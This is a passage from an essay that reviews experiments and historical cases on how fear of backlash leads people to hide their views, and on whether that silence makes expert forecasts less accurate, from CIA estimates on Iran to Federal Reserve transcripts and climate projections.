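Some experimenters have tried to make dissent less risky. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) noted that few American Democrats wanted to cut police budgets (25% in a 2021 poll), but most were afraid to say so. In their own survey, 80% of Democrats expected a significant or strong backlash if they opposed "defunding the police" on social media.

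The experimenters had Democrats and some independents read a newspaper article by a Princeton criminologist, who argued that more police officers mean less violent crime. They invited them to join a campaign against defunding the police, and asked those who joined whether they would post a tweet about the campaign. Both versions of the tweet linked to the article. One said that the person posting had seen the article before joining, and the other said after. Both statements were true, because everyone was shown the article twice.

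Of the people who could say "before", 66% agreed to post the tweet, compared with 55% of those who could only say "after". Everyone had read the same evidence, so it can't have persuaded one group more than the other. The difference is that "before" gives readers an innocent explanation for the writer's opinion. The gap disappeared in two similar experiments on less sensitive causes, rainforests and daylight saving time. None of these tweets were posted, because the experimenters had said they would post them only after surveying people in every US county, and they recruited too few people to do that.

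The justification also made others less likely to punish the writer. When other participants could deny the writer a $1 bonus, 47% of those who read the "after" version did so, compared with 40% of those who read the "before" version. A justification had a similar effect on conservatives who supported deporting all illegal immigrants from Mexico. Theirs was a television clip in which Tucker Carlson said that illegal immigrants commit far more violent crime than citizens, and it raised their willingness to tweet from 47% to 64%.

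Most research on immigration and crime contradicts Carlson, so a justification can make people more candid without making them more accurate. A justification also makes their statements harder to interpret, because zealots and moderates can use the same one. The experiment covers only people who had agreed to join the campaign and log in with their Twitter accounts, so the most frightened people had probably already dropped out.

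Still, the result suggests that a respectable study could begin to end a field's silence by giving people who already shared its conclusion a safe way to say so. This doesn't help with subjects that everyone has avoided, because there is no study to cite. People who want to keep a subject off limits also have a reason to attack the reputation of whoever publishes first, because, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, discrediting a source removes the protection it gives to those who cite it.

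### Correcting a mistaken view of what others think

If people keep quiet because they overestimate how many others disagree, telling them the true number may be enough to change that. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Riyadh with 500 married men aged 18 to 35. They attended in sessions of 30 men from the same neighbourhood, who on average knew half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, even though a good guess could earn them money.

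The experimenters told a random half of the men the real figure for their session. They then offered each man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't heard the figure, 23% chose the service, and the share was nine percentage points higher among those who had. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men and 6% of the others said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home. More of the informed men's wives had also been to interviews, but the sample was too small to tell whether more of them had found work.

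Here the experimenters did improve accuracy, but only about other people's opinions. The experiment could not settle whether women ought to work. A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed the underestimate but found a markedly different pattern for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. So it is risky to assume that people misjudge one another on every question related to a taboo.

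The Saudi men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives were the most wrong about it, while those who discussed it often were nearly right. This fits the theory of pluralistic ignorance well, although men with open-minded friends may also find the subject easier to bring up.

A professional society could run the same experiment by polling its members in confidence and publishing the result. But the poll would embolden dissenters only if they were more common than members had thought. If members guess that 30% of their colleagues doubt an orthodoxy and the published figure is 10%, the doubters will have learned something true, but they will probably speak up less than before.

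### Questions that hide each person's answer

Confidential polls work only if respondents believe their answers will stay confidential. In a *list experiment*, the researcher never learns any one person's answer, so respondents have less to fear.

Suppose a society wants to know how many of its members have dropped a study because they feared the reaction. It gives 500 members a list of three harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper in the past month", and asks only how many are true of them. It gives another 500 the same list plus a fourth statement, "I have dropped a study because I feared the reaction." If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second group's is 1.6, the difference of 0.2 implies that the fourth statement is true of about 20% of members. A member who answers "two" does not reveal which two. Someone who answers "four" does reveal having dropped a study, so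 the society should choose harmless statements that hardly anybody would answer all the same way.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If individual answers typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, the margin of error on the 20% is about 11 percentage points. If everyone told the truth, a direct question to the same 1,000 members would have a margin of only 2.5 points. The list is therefore worth using only when many people would lie if asked directly. Even with 4,003 respondents, as in Ithaka S+R's survey, the margin would be between five and six points, and the list would not correct for the 97% of people who never replied.

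Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment to check their Saudi results. In an online survey of about 1,500 men across the country, 82% said when asked directly that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and the list experiment's estimate was 80%. The similarity is reassuring, but only half of the sample was assigned to the list method, so the margin of error was probably ten points or more. The comparison rules out lying by most of the men, but perhaps not by one in twelve.

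A list experiment can show that people are hiding a belief, but not why they hold it. Other indirect polling methods, such as asking voters about their social circles, have the same limitation. If an academic society discovered that 40% of its members privately doubted a theory, it would still have to find out whether they had good reasons.

### Anonymous rounds of estimates

The *Delphi method* also hides who said what, but it lets people exchange reasons. Each member of a panel gives an estimate in private. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the arguments behind them, and the members revise their estimates. They usually do this two or three times, and the organiser takes the average or the median of the last round.

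Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the military. In an early trial, they asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest by the end. Nobody ever found out whether the estimates had become more accurate.

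Other researchers have tested Delphi panels on questions with known answers, and Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these studies in 1999. The panels were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. So there is some evidence that Delphi panels improve accuracy and not just candour. But many of the panels consisted of students answering almanac questions, such as the length of a river, which carry no career risk.

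It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from anonymity. Unlike people in a meeting, members of a Delphi panel answer separately, see a summary of the answers, get a second try and have their answers averaged. Any of these might help even if members felt no safer saying what they think.

Anonymity isn't enough when each person knows a different piece of bad news. If Joshi's three engineers sat on an anonymous panel and gave only numbers, the organiser would average three honest, reassuring estimates into another reassuring estimate, and everyone would feel confirmed. The panel would get the right answer only if the engineers also wrote down their reasons, but in a small field, colleagues might be able to guess who wrote what.

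### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A group can also assign someone to disagree. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested this on a hidden profile task. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the matter freely, but they also had more ill feeling, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The paper cautions that the benefit may be smaller when the shared facts are more misleading. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues also assigned advocates, and found that groups with advocates discussed more information, both shared and unshared.

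The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that someone assigned to disagree can replace a real dissenter. In an experiment she published with colleagues in 2001, some groups included a person who sincerely disagreed with the majority, and others included one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to come up with more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Nemeth's explanation is that nobody has to take objections seriously from someone playing a role. But she measured people's thinking rather than whether they reached the right answer.

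In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured how initial disagreement affects group decisions. They had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates in a hidden profile. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even when no member initially favoured the right candidate. Twenty years earlier, Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but their results didn't show this. When they split a group's support between two wrong candidates, B and C, only 12% of groups chose the right candidate, A, compared with 24% when most members favoured B. That comparison involved only 38 groups, though, so the later result is probably the better guide.

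Sincere dissenters may be better than devil's advocates in a laboratory where dissent carries little risk, but on a dangerous subject they are the people who keep quiet. A devil's advocate has a visible excuse, much like the people who could tweet that they had read the article first. If a committee asks a junior economist to make the best case against a popular policy, her colleagues can't infer much about her politics from how well she does it. Nemeth's comparison leaves out this advantage because her participants had little to lose. A committee could try to combine sincerity with the excuse by giving the role to someone who privately holds the view, if it could identify that person without exposing her.

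### Joint studies by opponents

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed *adversarial collaboration*, in which scientists who disagree design and carry out studies together. They agree in advance on a test both sides consider fair, often with a neutral colleague as referee. Cory Clark, who led the research on censorship and taboos in psychology, runs a project at the University of Pennsylvania that encourages such collaborations on polarising subjects. She told Undark that she believes many scientific disputes could be resolved this way, in an interview that Social Science Space republished in 2024 as *A Behavioral Scientist's Take on the Dangers of Self-Censorship in Science*.

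Kahneman resolved one of his own disputes by working with his opponent. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, and in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the result in 2023. They found that each side had been partly right, in a way neither had worked out alone: happiness levelled off among the unhappiest fifth or so of people and kept rising for the rest.

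Also in 2023, Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams reviewed research on a more sensitive subject, gender bias in American academic science, about which they had differing views. They concluded that women on the tenure track did about as well as men in grant applications, journal acceptances and letters of recommendation, better in hiring, and worse in teaching evaluations and pay. Activists on either side could dislike some of these findings, which is some evidence that the collaborators didn't just favor one side.

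Neither case has a comparison group, so we can't know whether the same people would have reached worse conclusions working separately. Joint studies also need people on both sides who are willing to be named. They may protect someone who already disagrees in public, since a colleague from the other side will vouch for the method. But a researcher who has told nobody what she thinks can't be invited to collaborate as an opponent.

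### Scoring experts on a dangerous question

None of these experiments combined a politically dangerous subject, a group of experts and forecasts that the experimenter could score. RAND's bomb panel asked experts about an extremely dangerous subject, but there was no outcome to score their estimates against. The Delphi trials that Rowe and Wright reviewed used questions with known answers, but the questions were politically safe. Braghieri asked about sensitive topics, but he studied students and the opinions they stated. Angeli and Lowe studied academics on a sensitive topic, but compared the academics' tweets with their behaviour rather than with any fact about the world.

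An experiment with all three could ask 200 health economists the earlier question about cuts to a vaccination programme, and tell a random half of them that their names will appear next to their forecasts. Suppose the anonymous economists give the right answer, 38%, on average, while the named ones ignore the election and average 20%. If forecasts typically vary by about 20 points around the average, this difference would be more than six times its standard error. The experimenter would know within a day that naming the experts had changed their answers.

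Showing that publicity had made them less accurate would take far longer. Their anonymous forecasts would have a better Brier score by 0.0324 on average, but luck changes the score on any single question by much more than that. If the government leaves the programme alone, as it will 62% of the time, the economists who avoided the subject will score better. The experimenter would need almost 120 separate questions like this one before the expected gain in accuracy was twice its standard error. Recruiting more economists wouldn't help, because they would all be forecasting the same events. This may be one reason experimenters have learned much more about candour than about accuracy.

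## Forecasts and strategic advice given under political pressure

Governments, central banks and scientific panels have made many predictions under political pressure, and some can now be checked against what happened. The effect of pressure is harder to isolate in these records than in an experiment, because nobody assigned the pressure at random. But the forecasters were experts with careers to lose, unlike the students in most laboratory studies.

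Experts also make bad forecasts for ordinary reasons, such as poor information. Blaming an error on silence requires evidence that someone knew or suspected the forecast was wrong, kept quiet for fear of the consequences, and would have improved the forecast by speaking up.

### Iran before the revolution

In August 1978, five months before the Shah of Iran fled, American intelligence officials circulated a draft estimate called "Iran: Continuity Through 1985". The draft avoided serious speculation about any other outcome, according to the CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report on Intelligence Judgments* (1984).

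After strikes and riots had made the draft obsolete, the head of the CIA's analysis centre asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception, to find out how the analysts had gone wrong. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) examined what the centre knew and wrote between mid-1977 and early November 1978. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis reprinted most of that report with comments by CIA reviewers, and described some things he had left out.

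According to a 1976 review, meeting the Shah's opponents was "politically difficult and sensitive" for American embassy staff in Iran. The few opponents they did meet were mostly secular, middle-class politicians who turned out to matter little. Khomeini's sermons circulated freely on cassette, but the Americans in Tehran obtained only one tape, even though the CIA's lead analyst had told officers there where in the bazaar to look.

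Few officials in Washington wanted bad news either. A House subcommittee concluded in January 1979 that the administration was too set in its attitude toward the Shah to take much interest in his opponents. UPI's *Pointing the Finger* (1979) quotes one analyst as saying, "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran." MuckRock's *Declassified CIA memo shows how long it took for the US Intelligence* reports that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, did not ask for a report on the opposition until October 1978.

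Throughout the period, the CIA's analysts wrote no paper mainly about whether the Shah might fall. They were sure that he would use force if things became serious and that his opponents would split. Devlin and Jervis point out that events could disprove these beliefs only when it was too late for a useful warning. The analysts took the Shah's restraint as a sign that he wasn't in much danger.

CIA analysts are not allowed to comment on American policy. In 1978 the embassy's cables showed that the United States was urging the Shah to keep liberalising, yet the analysts kept predicting a crackdown and never mentioned the conflict. When Jervis asked them why, they were startled and said they hadn't noticed it. This is the best evidence in the case that avoiding a subject can stop people from thinking about it, although the analysts were obeying a rule rather than hiding something they believed.

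Jervis then avoided the same subject himself. His first draft had several pages on it, but he deleted most of the detail because he expected the report to leak and didn't want to give the Carter administration's critics more to use against it. CIA reviewers later complained that the report paid too little attention to the political context.

### How much politics mattered

Jervis doubts that political pressure explains much of the failure. The State Department's intelligence bureau was closer to policymakers than the CIA and should have felt more pressure, but it was more pessimistic about the Shah. Journalists and most foreign diplomats had less reason to flatter him, but they were no quicker to see the danger. Devlin and Jervis attribute the failure more to thin information, old assumptions, an isolated staff of only two political and two economic analysts, and a format that favored short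 items about the latest news. The Shah was also hiding his cancer, which may help explain why he didn't crack down.

The CIA's reviewers thought that American policy had mattered more than this. One of them, David Blee, had proposed the estimate on Iran and titled it "Iran: How Reliable an Ally?" He recalled that the Defense Department's intelligence agency had ordered its representatives to oppose the title because it seemed to cast doubt on military aid to the Shah. His account is good evidence of pressure to change the title, but not that any analyst withheld a fact.

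According to the 1984 memo, America's long ties with SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, distorted US intelligence. But Jervis found that almost none of the reports on Iran's internal politics came from SAVAK. His account is more convincing because he read the reports, while the memo is based on conversations with officials. He thought the Americans were hampered more by knowing very little than by being misled by SAVAK.

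More candour might not have helped much. Balzer (2019), in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*, shows that clear warnings reached the White House in September. The White House official responsible for Iran told Carter that the country "could be ripe for full-scale revolution", and State Department analysts thought the Shah might have to abdicate by 1985, though they put the chance below 50%. The administration still held no policy meeting on Iran between late August and late October. Balzer concludes that policy failed more than intelligence did. Jervis offers the more charitable explanation that senior officials were busy with the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel.

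Past false alarms are another ordinary explanation. The head of the analysis centre, Robert Bowie, recalled that estimates in the 1950s and 1960s had repeatedly forecast the Shah's fall. An analyst who had seen those warnings fail would have been cautious about issuing another, even if nobody in Washington had worried about offending the Shah. But as with Eastern Europe before 1989, a cautious analyst could still have given collapse a modest chance instead of leaving it out.

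### The Senate votes against studying surrender

In the summer of 1958, the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported that the Defense Department was paying for studies of how the United States might surrender. The Senate spent a full day on what Time magazine called "the year's silliest issue" and voted 88 to 2 to forbid such spending. Senator Richard Russell's amendment also put at risk the salary of any official who allowed such a study, according to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004).

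Much of the anger fell on *Strategic Surrender*, a book by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND that was mainly a history of how the losing countries surrendered in the Second World War. He had started it with public money under President Truman and finished it, working part-time, in 1958. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *Strategic Surrender*, recommended most of the book's questions to senior officers, who would have to hand over power to civilians at the end of a war. A month later, the magazine's *More About Strategic Surrender* suggested that people had confused the book with an unidentified agency's separate study of survival and surrender.

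If the United States had been losing a nuclear war, its leaders would have needed to know who could negotiate, how to make scattered forces stop firing and what terms to ask for. The amendment discouraged officials from paying anyone to work this out in advance. Senators could reasonably reply that the Soviet Union might act more boldly if it learned that the Pentagon was planning for defeat.

The loss from the ban could have been serious or close to nothing. Nobody can test the resulting advice, because the war never happened. The ban covered only US surrender, so researchers could still study ceasefires or an enemy's surrender. In 1971 Fred Iklé, who had worked at RAND, published a book on how wars end. Officials may also have avoided related subjects, as happened with gun research after 1996, but showing this would require comparing studies of how wars end from before and after the vote.

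### A market in Middle East events

According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, DARPA, the Pentagon agency for high-risk research, began funding work on prediction markets in 2001. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example $1, if an event happens. If the contract sells for 30 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as about 30% likely. The Policy Analysis Market would have let people trade on events in the Middle East.

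The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market, told Nextgov (*DOD's misguided bet on the future*, 2003) that it was meant to forecast broad matters, such as a country's economy or military growth and the effect on American casualties. But traders could also have bet on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Senators attacked the plan in July 2003, and the Pentagon cancelled it on July 29, three days before the planned launch.

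Hanson had hoped a market would help with the kind of problem the CIA may have had in Iran. Officials "know there are certain things their bosses want to hear," he said in Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004), whereas a trader earns money by being right. IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) reported that similar markets already had good records. The University of Iowa said its election market had been more accurate than polls 76% of the time.

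That comparison makes the market look better than it is, because a poll measures opinion on the day and doesn't try to predict how opinion will change. In 2008, the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien adjusted the polls for this and found that they did better than the Iowa market. Election traders also have plenty of public information, which people trading on Middle Eastern coups would often have lacked.

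The cancellation therefore deprived the government of an experiment, but possibly not of any useful forecasts. At the time, one of the two main contractors still hadn't chosen what its market would cover, according to Hanson, and half a dozen other teams had only just won grants of $100,000 each. American intelligence agencies opened an internal prediction market in 2010 and began a large forecasting tournament the following year. These projects provided some of the knowledge the cancelled experiment would have produced, but only after a seven-year delay that included most of the Iraq war.

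The senators objected to the method, not the subject. Many people thought it was obscene to make money from a murder, and some worried that terrorists would bet on their own attacks. Government analysts could still write about Arafat's death in a secret report. According to Looney, the agency had also lost goodwill earlier that year, when Congress moved to scale back the agency's plan to search commercial databases for signs of terrorism.

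### Central bankers discover the tapes

The Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates had long taped its meetings so that staff could write the minutes. Most members assumed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, they learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts going back to 1976. It soon agreed to publish them, with a delay of five years. From then on, members did the same job knowing that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

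The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that members tested new ideas in free discussion and rejected many of them, and he feared that publicity would discourage this. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found evidence supporting his concern, as members were less inclined to disagree openly with the chairman's proposals after 1993. They add in a VoxEU article that "off the cuff" remarks and interruptions gave way to more prepared statements.

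Spoken disagreement matters because so little of it shows up in the votes. Ellen Meade had earlier found that between 1989 and 1997 members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30% of the time in discussion but less than 10% of the time in votes. A member could argue against a proposal and then vote for it to keep the committee united. Once the transcripts were public, this could make the member look inconsistent.

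In 2018 the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to sort what members said at 149 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee between 1987 and 2006 into 40 topics. They compared newer members with longer-serving ones, reasoning that newcomers have more to prove and so would react more to being recorded. After 1993, newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But they took less part in the policy debate and kept closer to the topics Greenspan raised.

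Hansen and colleagues also measured whether other members later took up topics a newer member had raised. By this measure, newer members had more influence after 1993, which suggests that the gain from preparation was larger than the loss from conformity. But a well-prepared speech can be influential and wrong, and neither team tested whether the committee's decisions or forecasts improved. Members may also have moved their arguments to private conversations before the meeting, in which case disagreement fell less than the transcripts suggest.

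The Federal Reserve studies are the most convincing evidence that exposure changed what experts told one another, because one decision affected everyone on a known date. They also give reason not to assume that less open disagreement means worse judgment.

### Climate scientists and least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, found that scientists had under-predicted at least some of the main effects of global warming, particularly in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports on physical science, and that over-prediction was less common. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Critics of climate science have often accused researchers of the opposite tendency, alarmism.

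Sea level is the best example. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with the IPCC's central projection of 2 millimetres. According to Pieuvre, a science news service in Quebec, an earlier comparison by Roger Pielke Jr found that two of three previous IPCC reports had predicted less sea level rise than occurred.

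The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but these figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists couldn't yet model it well. Like a forecast from an imaginary institute that ignores an election, the projection could be wrong because of what it omits, and it will be too low if the ice speeds up. The IPCC stated the omission openly, but only people who read beyond the headline range could allow for it.

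Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one because they value restraint, scepticism and dispassion. They see outside pressure as another cause, but not necessarily the main one. A glaciologist with no political worries could make the same mistake. Separating the two explanations would require comparing predictions in politically charged subjects with predictions in equally uncertain subjects that the public ignores.

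Temperature forecasts give little support to the idea of a general bias. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with what happened, and the number rose to 14 after they corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg likewise wrote that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Some of the newest models project warming that is too fast.

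Scientists also face pressure to sound more certain or more alarmed. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* complains that people now treat talk of uncertainty about climate change as a form of denial. So the direction of the pressure is disputed. IPCC authors were probably too cautious about ice and sea level, but it would be a mistake to raise every climate forecast by a fixed amount on the assumption that scientists are holding back.

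### Asking voters about their friends

Some voters may hide an unpopular choice from pollsters. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) asked people both how they would vote and what share of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. In the 2016 American election, answers about social contacts predicted the whole spread of votes more accurately, on two standard measures, than answers about people's own vote. The question about contacts also improved predictions of the 2017 French presidential election. But it was less accurate than the usual question in predicting the gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in the national popular vote, as ACSH, an American science advocacy group, pointed out.

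Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues found in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (2022) that the method also worked in the Netherlands in 2017 and Sweden in 2018. In the United States in 2020, it again did better overall than the usual question, but it wrongly suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College, as Galesic (2020) acknowledged.

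In 2024, a French trader who won tens of millions of dollars betting on Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had commissioned polls asking people how they thought their neighbours would vote. His success is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the election result didn't depend on what his polls asked, and the press rarely interviews traders who asked the same question and lost.

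Mirta Galesic told the Santa Fe Institute that people are less embarrassed to report a friend's unpopular choice than their own. But asking people about their friends might improve forecasts for reasons unrelated to fear. If 1,000 people each describe ten friends, the pollster also learns something about up to 10,000 voters, including people who never answer polls. Friends also influence each other, so a voter whose friends mostly disagree with her may change her mind before election day.

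Researchers did test whether hidden support for Trump or ordinary error better explained the mistakes in the 2016 polls, and their evidence suggests that hidden support was not the main cause. The political scientist Alexander Coppock ran a list experiment and found no sign that Trump's supporters were lying to pollsters. The polling profession's own review attributed more of the error to voters who decided late and to state polls that included too many college graduates.

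### Economists who have to stay cheerful

In June 2023 the securities regulator in Shenzhen, China, sent a warning letter to the brokerage China Merchants Securities about a February report in which the firm predicted that the stock market would lose momentum in the coming years. The regulator accused the firm of failing to do "rigorous analysis". According to the NZ Herald, many economists had begun to avoid sensitive topics or to use euphemisms such as "subdued inflation". The main index of large Chinese companies fell about 11% in 2023, so the forecast was right at least for that year.

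Econbrowser's *First thing we do, let's gag all the economists* (2023) notes that American administrations also control what their appointees say about policy. The Chinese government, however, was pressuring economists at private firms and universities. Freedom House's *The Boomerang Effect of Beijing's Economic Censorship* reports that when Beijing announced a huge stimulus package in 2024, foreign commentators doubted it would work for long, but critical analysis by Chinese economists was missing. Freedom House suggests that the government may be blinding itself, although officials could still be getting franker advice in private.

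Comparing forecasts by economists in Beijing and London may not show how political pressure affects them, because the official statistics used to judge the forecasts may be under the same pressure. Rhodium Group, a research firm, argues that China's slowdown has been far more severe than the government's figures show. Suppose the government reports growth of 5% when the truth is 3%. An economist who repeats the official target of 5% gets a perfect score, while one who correctly forecasts 3% appears to have missed by two percentage points.

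*Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2021) reports that governments in the United States, Britain and Sweden overestimated short-term growth by 10% to 13% during election campaigns. If growth is going to be 2%, this means a forecast of about 2.2%. Politics is the likely cause, since there is no obvious reason why economies should be harder to forecast just before an election.

But forecasts can be politically biased without anyone feeling pressure. The economist Aeimit Lakdawala identified the politics of 122 American forecasters at banks, consulting firms and universities, and found that the Republicans predicted higher growth when a Republican was president, by 10% to 15% of the average growth rate. Their errors were also larger at those times. These economists worked outside the government and had clients who wanted accurate forecasts, so they probably believed what they wrote.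 Their bias was about as large as that of governments before elections. A finance ministry's optimistic forecast could therefore come from officials who like their minister's policies, in which case telling them to speak freely wouldn't correct it.

A forecast can also miss because people acted on it. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show that a forecaster who only wants to be accurate may do best to give a biased forecast when she is unsure how policymakers will respond to it. Suppose inflation will be 4% if the central bank does nothing. There is a 50% chance that the bank ignores her forecast, and a 50% chance that it lowers inflation by one point for every point by which her forecast exceeds its 2% target. If she forecasts *f*, her expected squared error is

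½(4 − *f*)² + ½(6 − 2*f*)²

Her expected squared error is smallest when *f* is 3.2. Inflation will then be either 4% or 2.8%, an average of 3.4%, so her forecasts will be 0.2 points too low on average. An auditor who saw a long run of them might accuse her of lowering them to please the government. If she corrected the bias by forecasting 3.33%, her expected squared error would rise from 0.40 to 0.44.

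### Railways that cost too much

The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has tried to separate political pressure from honest error. In a 2002 study, he and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than planners had predicted. Rail projects went over budget by an average of 45%, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, says that his team tested technical, economic, psychological and political explanations, and that the political one fitted best. Planners who are merely optimistic should learn from decades of overruns, but those who need low estimates to get projects approved have no reason to correct them. Forecasters confirmed in interviews that planners gave low estimates for this reason.

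The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau gave a rival explanation for cost overruns in 2013. In a hypothetical case, ten towns each want a tram that will cost $100 million. Honest forecasters estimate $80 million in five towns and $120 million in the other five. If the government builds only the trams with the lower estimate, each will go 25% over budget, although the forecasts were right on average. This can explain part of the pattern of overruns, but not why forecasters would admit to lowering their estimates under pressure.

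Flyvbjerg's research comes closest to showing that political pressure, rather than ordinary error, made forecasts wrong. But the planners knowingly underestimated costs to win money, which is different from staying silent on a taboo subject. They might have given low estimates even if anyone could discuss overruns freely.

### The silences that nobody remembers

The tram example also applies to research on silence. A historian who looks only at famous failures will find an avoided subject behind many of them, because most organisations avoid some subjects. Suppose a government makes 100 forecasts on politically dangerous questions and 100 on safe ones, and gets 20 wrong in each group. Someone who collects the 20 failures on dangerous questions will have 20 vivid stories about silence, although silence made no difference to the error rate.

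Iran is a well-known forecasting failure because the Shah fell in 1979. American diplomats who neglected his opponents in 1968 and expected him to survive another ten years were right, and forecast better than anyone who kept predicting his overthrow. Likewise, forecasters who neglected the opposition in Eastern Europe and expected its communist governments to survive were right for decades before 1989. Avoiding a subject may do no harm for decades and then a great deal in a single year, so estimates of the average harm will be too high if they draw only on failures and too low if they draw only on quiet years.

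To avoid this problem, researchers have to choose the forecasts before they know which ones failed. The study of government growth forecasts came close to this by including forecasts made during and outside election campaigns, whether or not they proved accurate. A similar study of intelligence estimates could take every country on which the CIA wrote one in the 1970s, record how much contact American officials had with the opposition, and count how often governments fell when the CIA had expected them to last. The United States tended to avoid the opposition in countries where it liked the ruler, and those rulers may have been more or less secure than others to begin with, so the study would have to allow for any such difference.

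## Evidence that avoiding a subject protects something

Organisations that avoid a subject are often protecting something else. A public health institute, for example, might give vaccine advice that both Democrats and Republicans follow. Its researchers could also study how abortion restrictions affect women's health, but if several universities already do this, one more paper would add little. It might also lead half the country to ignore the institute's next vaccine warning, and a hostile legislature might cut the institute's budget. Colleagues who agree about viruses might argue over abortion. An honest researcher could reasonably avoid the subject, which is close to what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the Kolmogorov option.

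Whether she would be right depends on how the public, the legislature and her colleagues would react, and researchers have tested some of these reactions.

### What *Nature* lost by endorsing Joe Biden

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of the endorsement affects trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, a random half of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design.

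Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed, and 0.63 lower for being unbiased, than those who read about the design. The first drop was more than twice the existing partisan gap, since without the endorsement Trump supporters rated the journal's knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. All participants could then ask for articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. About 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

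The journal got almost nothing in return. Biden supporters trusted it only slightly more, and hardly anyone changed their opinion of either candidate.

Trump supporters also became less trusting of American scientists in general, but by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of a loss of trust in scientists as a whole. Participants answered the questions straight after reading the message, so the experiment can't show how long the distrust lasts. It also can't show how much the real endorsement reduced trust, since many Americans never heard of it.

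A neutral reputation can be valuable. *Endorsements vs. information* describes an October 2020 experiment that tested how endorsements of the coming COVID-19 vaccine affected Americans' intentions to get vaccinated. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share who intended to get vaccinated by 5.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between the parties. An endorsement by Trump lowered the share by about nine points and divided people by party.

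Hyde (2026), in *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, concludes from evidence like Zhang's that scientists should generally stay out of politics, except in rare cases where science gains more than it loses in public trust. This seems right for endorsements, but a criminologist who studies whether gun laws reduce murders isn't telling anyone how to vote. Fauci himself gave advice on one of the most politicised subjects in the country.

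### What scientists lose by discussing contested research

Supporting a policy may damage scientists' credibility less than supporting a candidate. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues found that climate scientists who advocated policies lost little or no credibility, except when they supported nuclear power.

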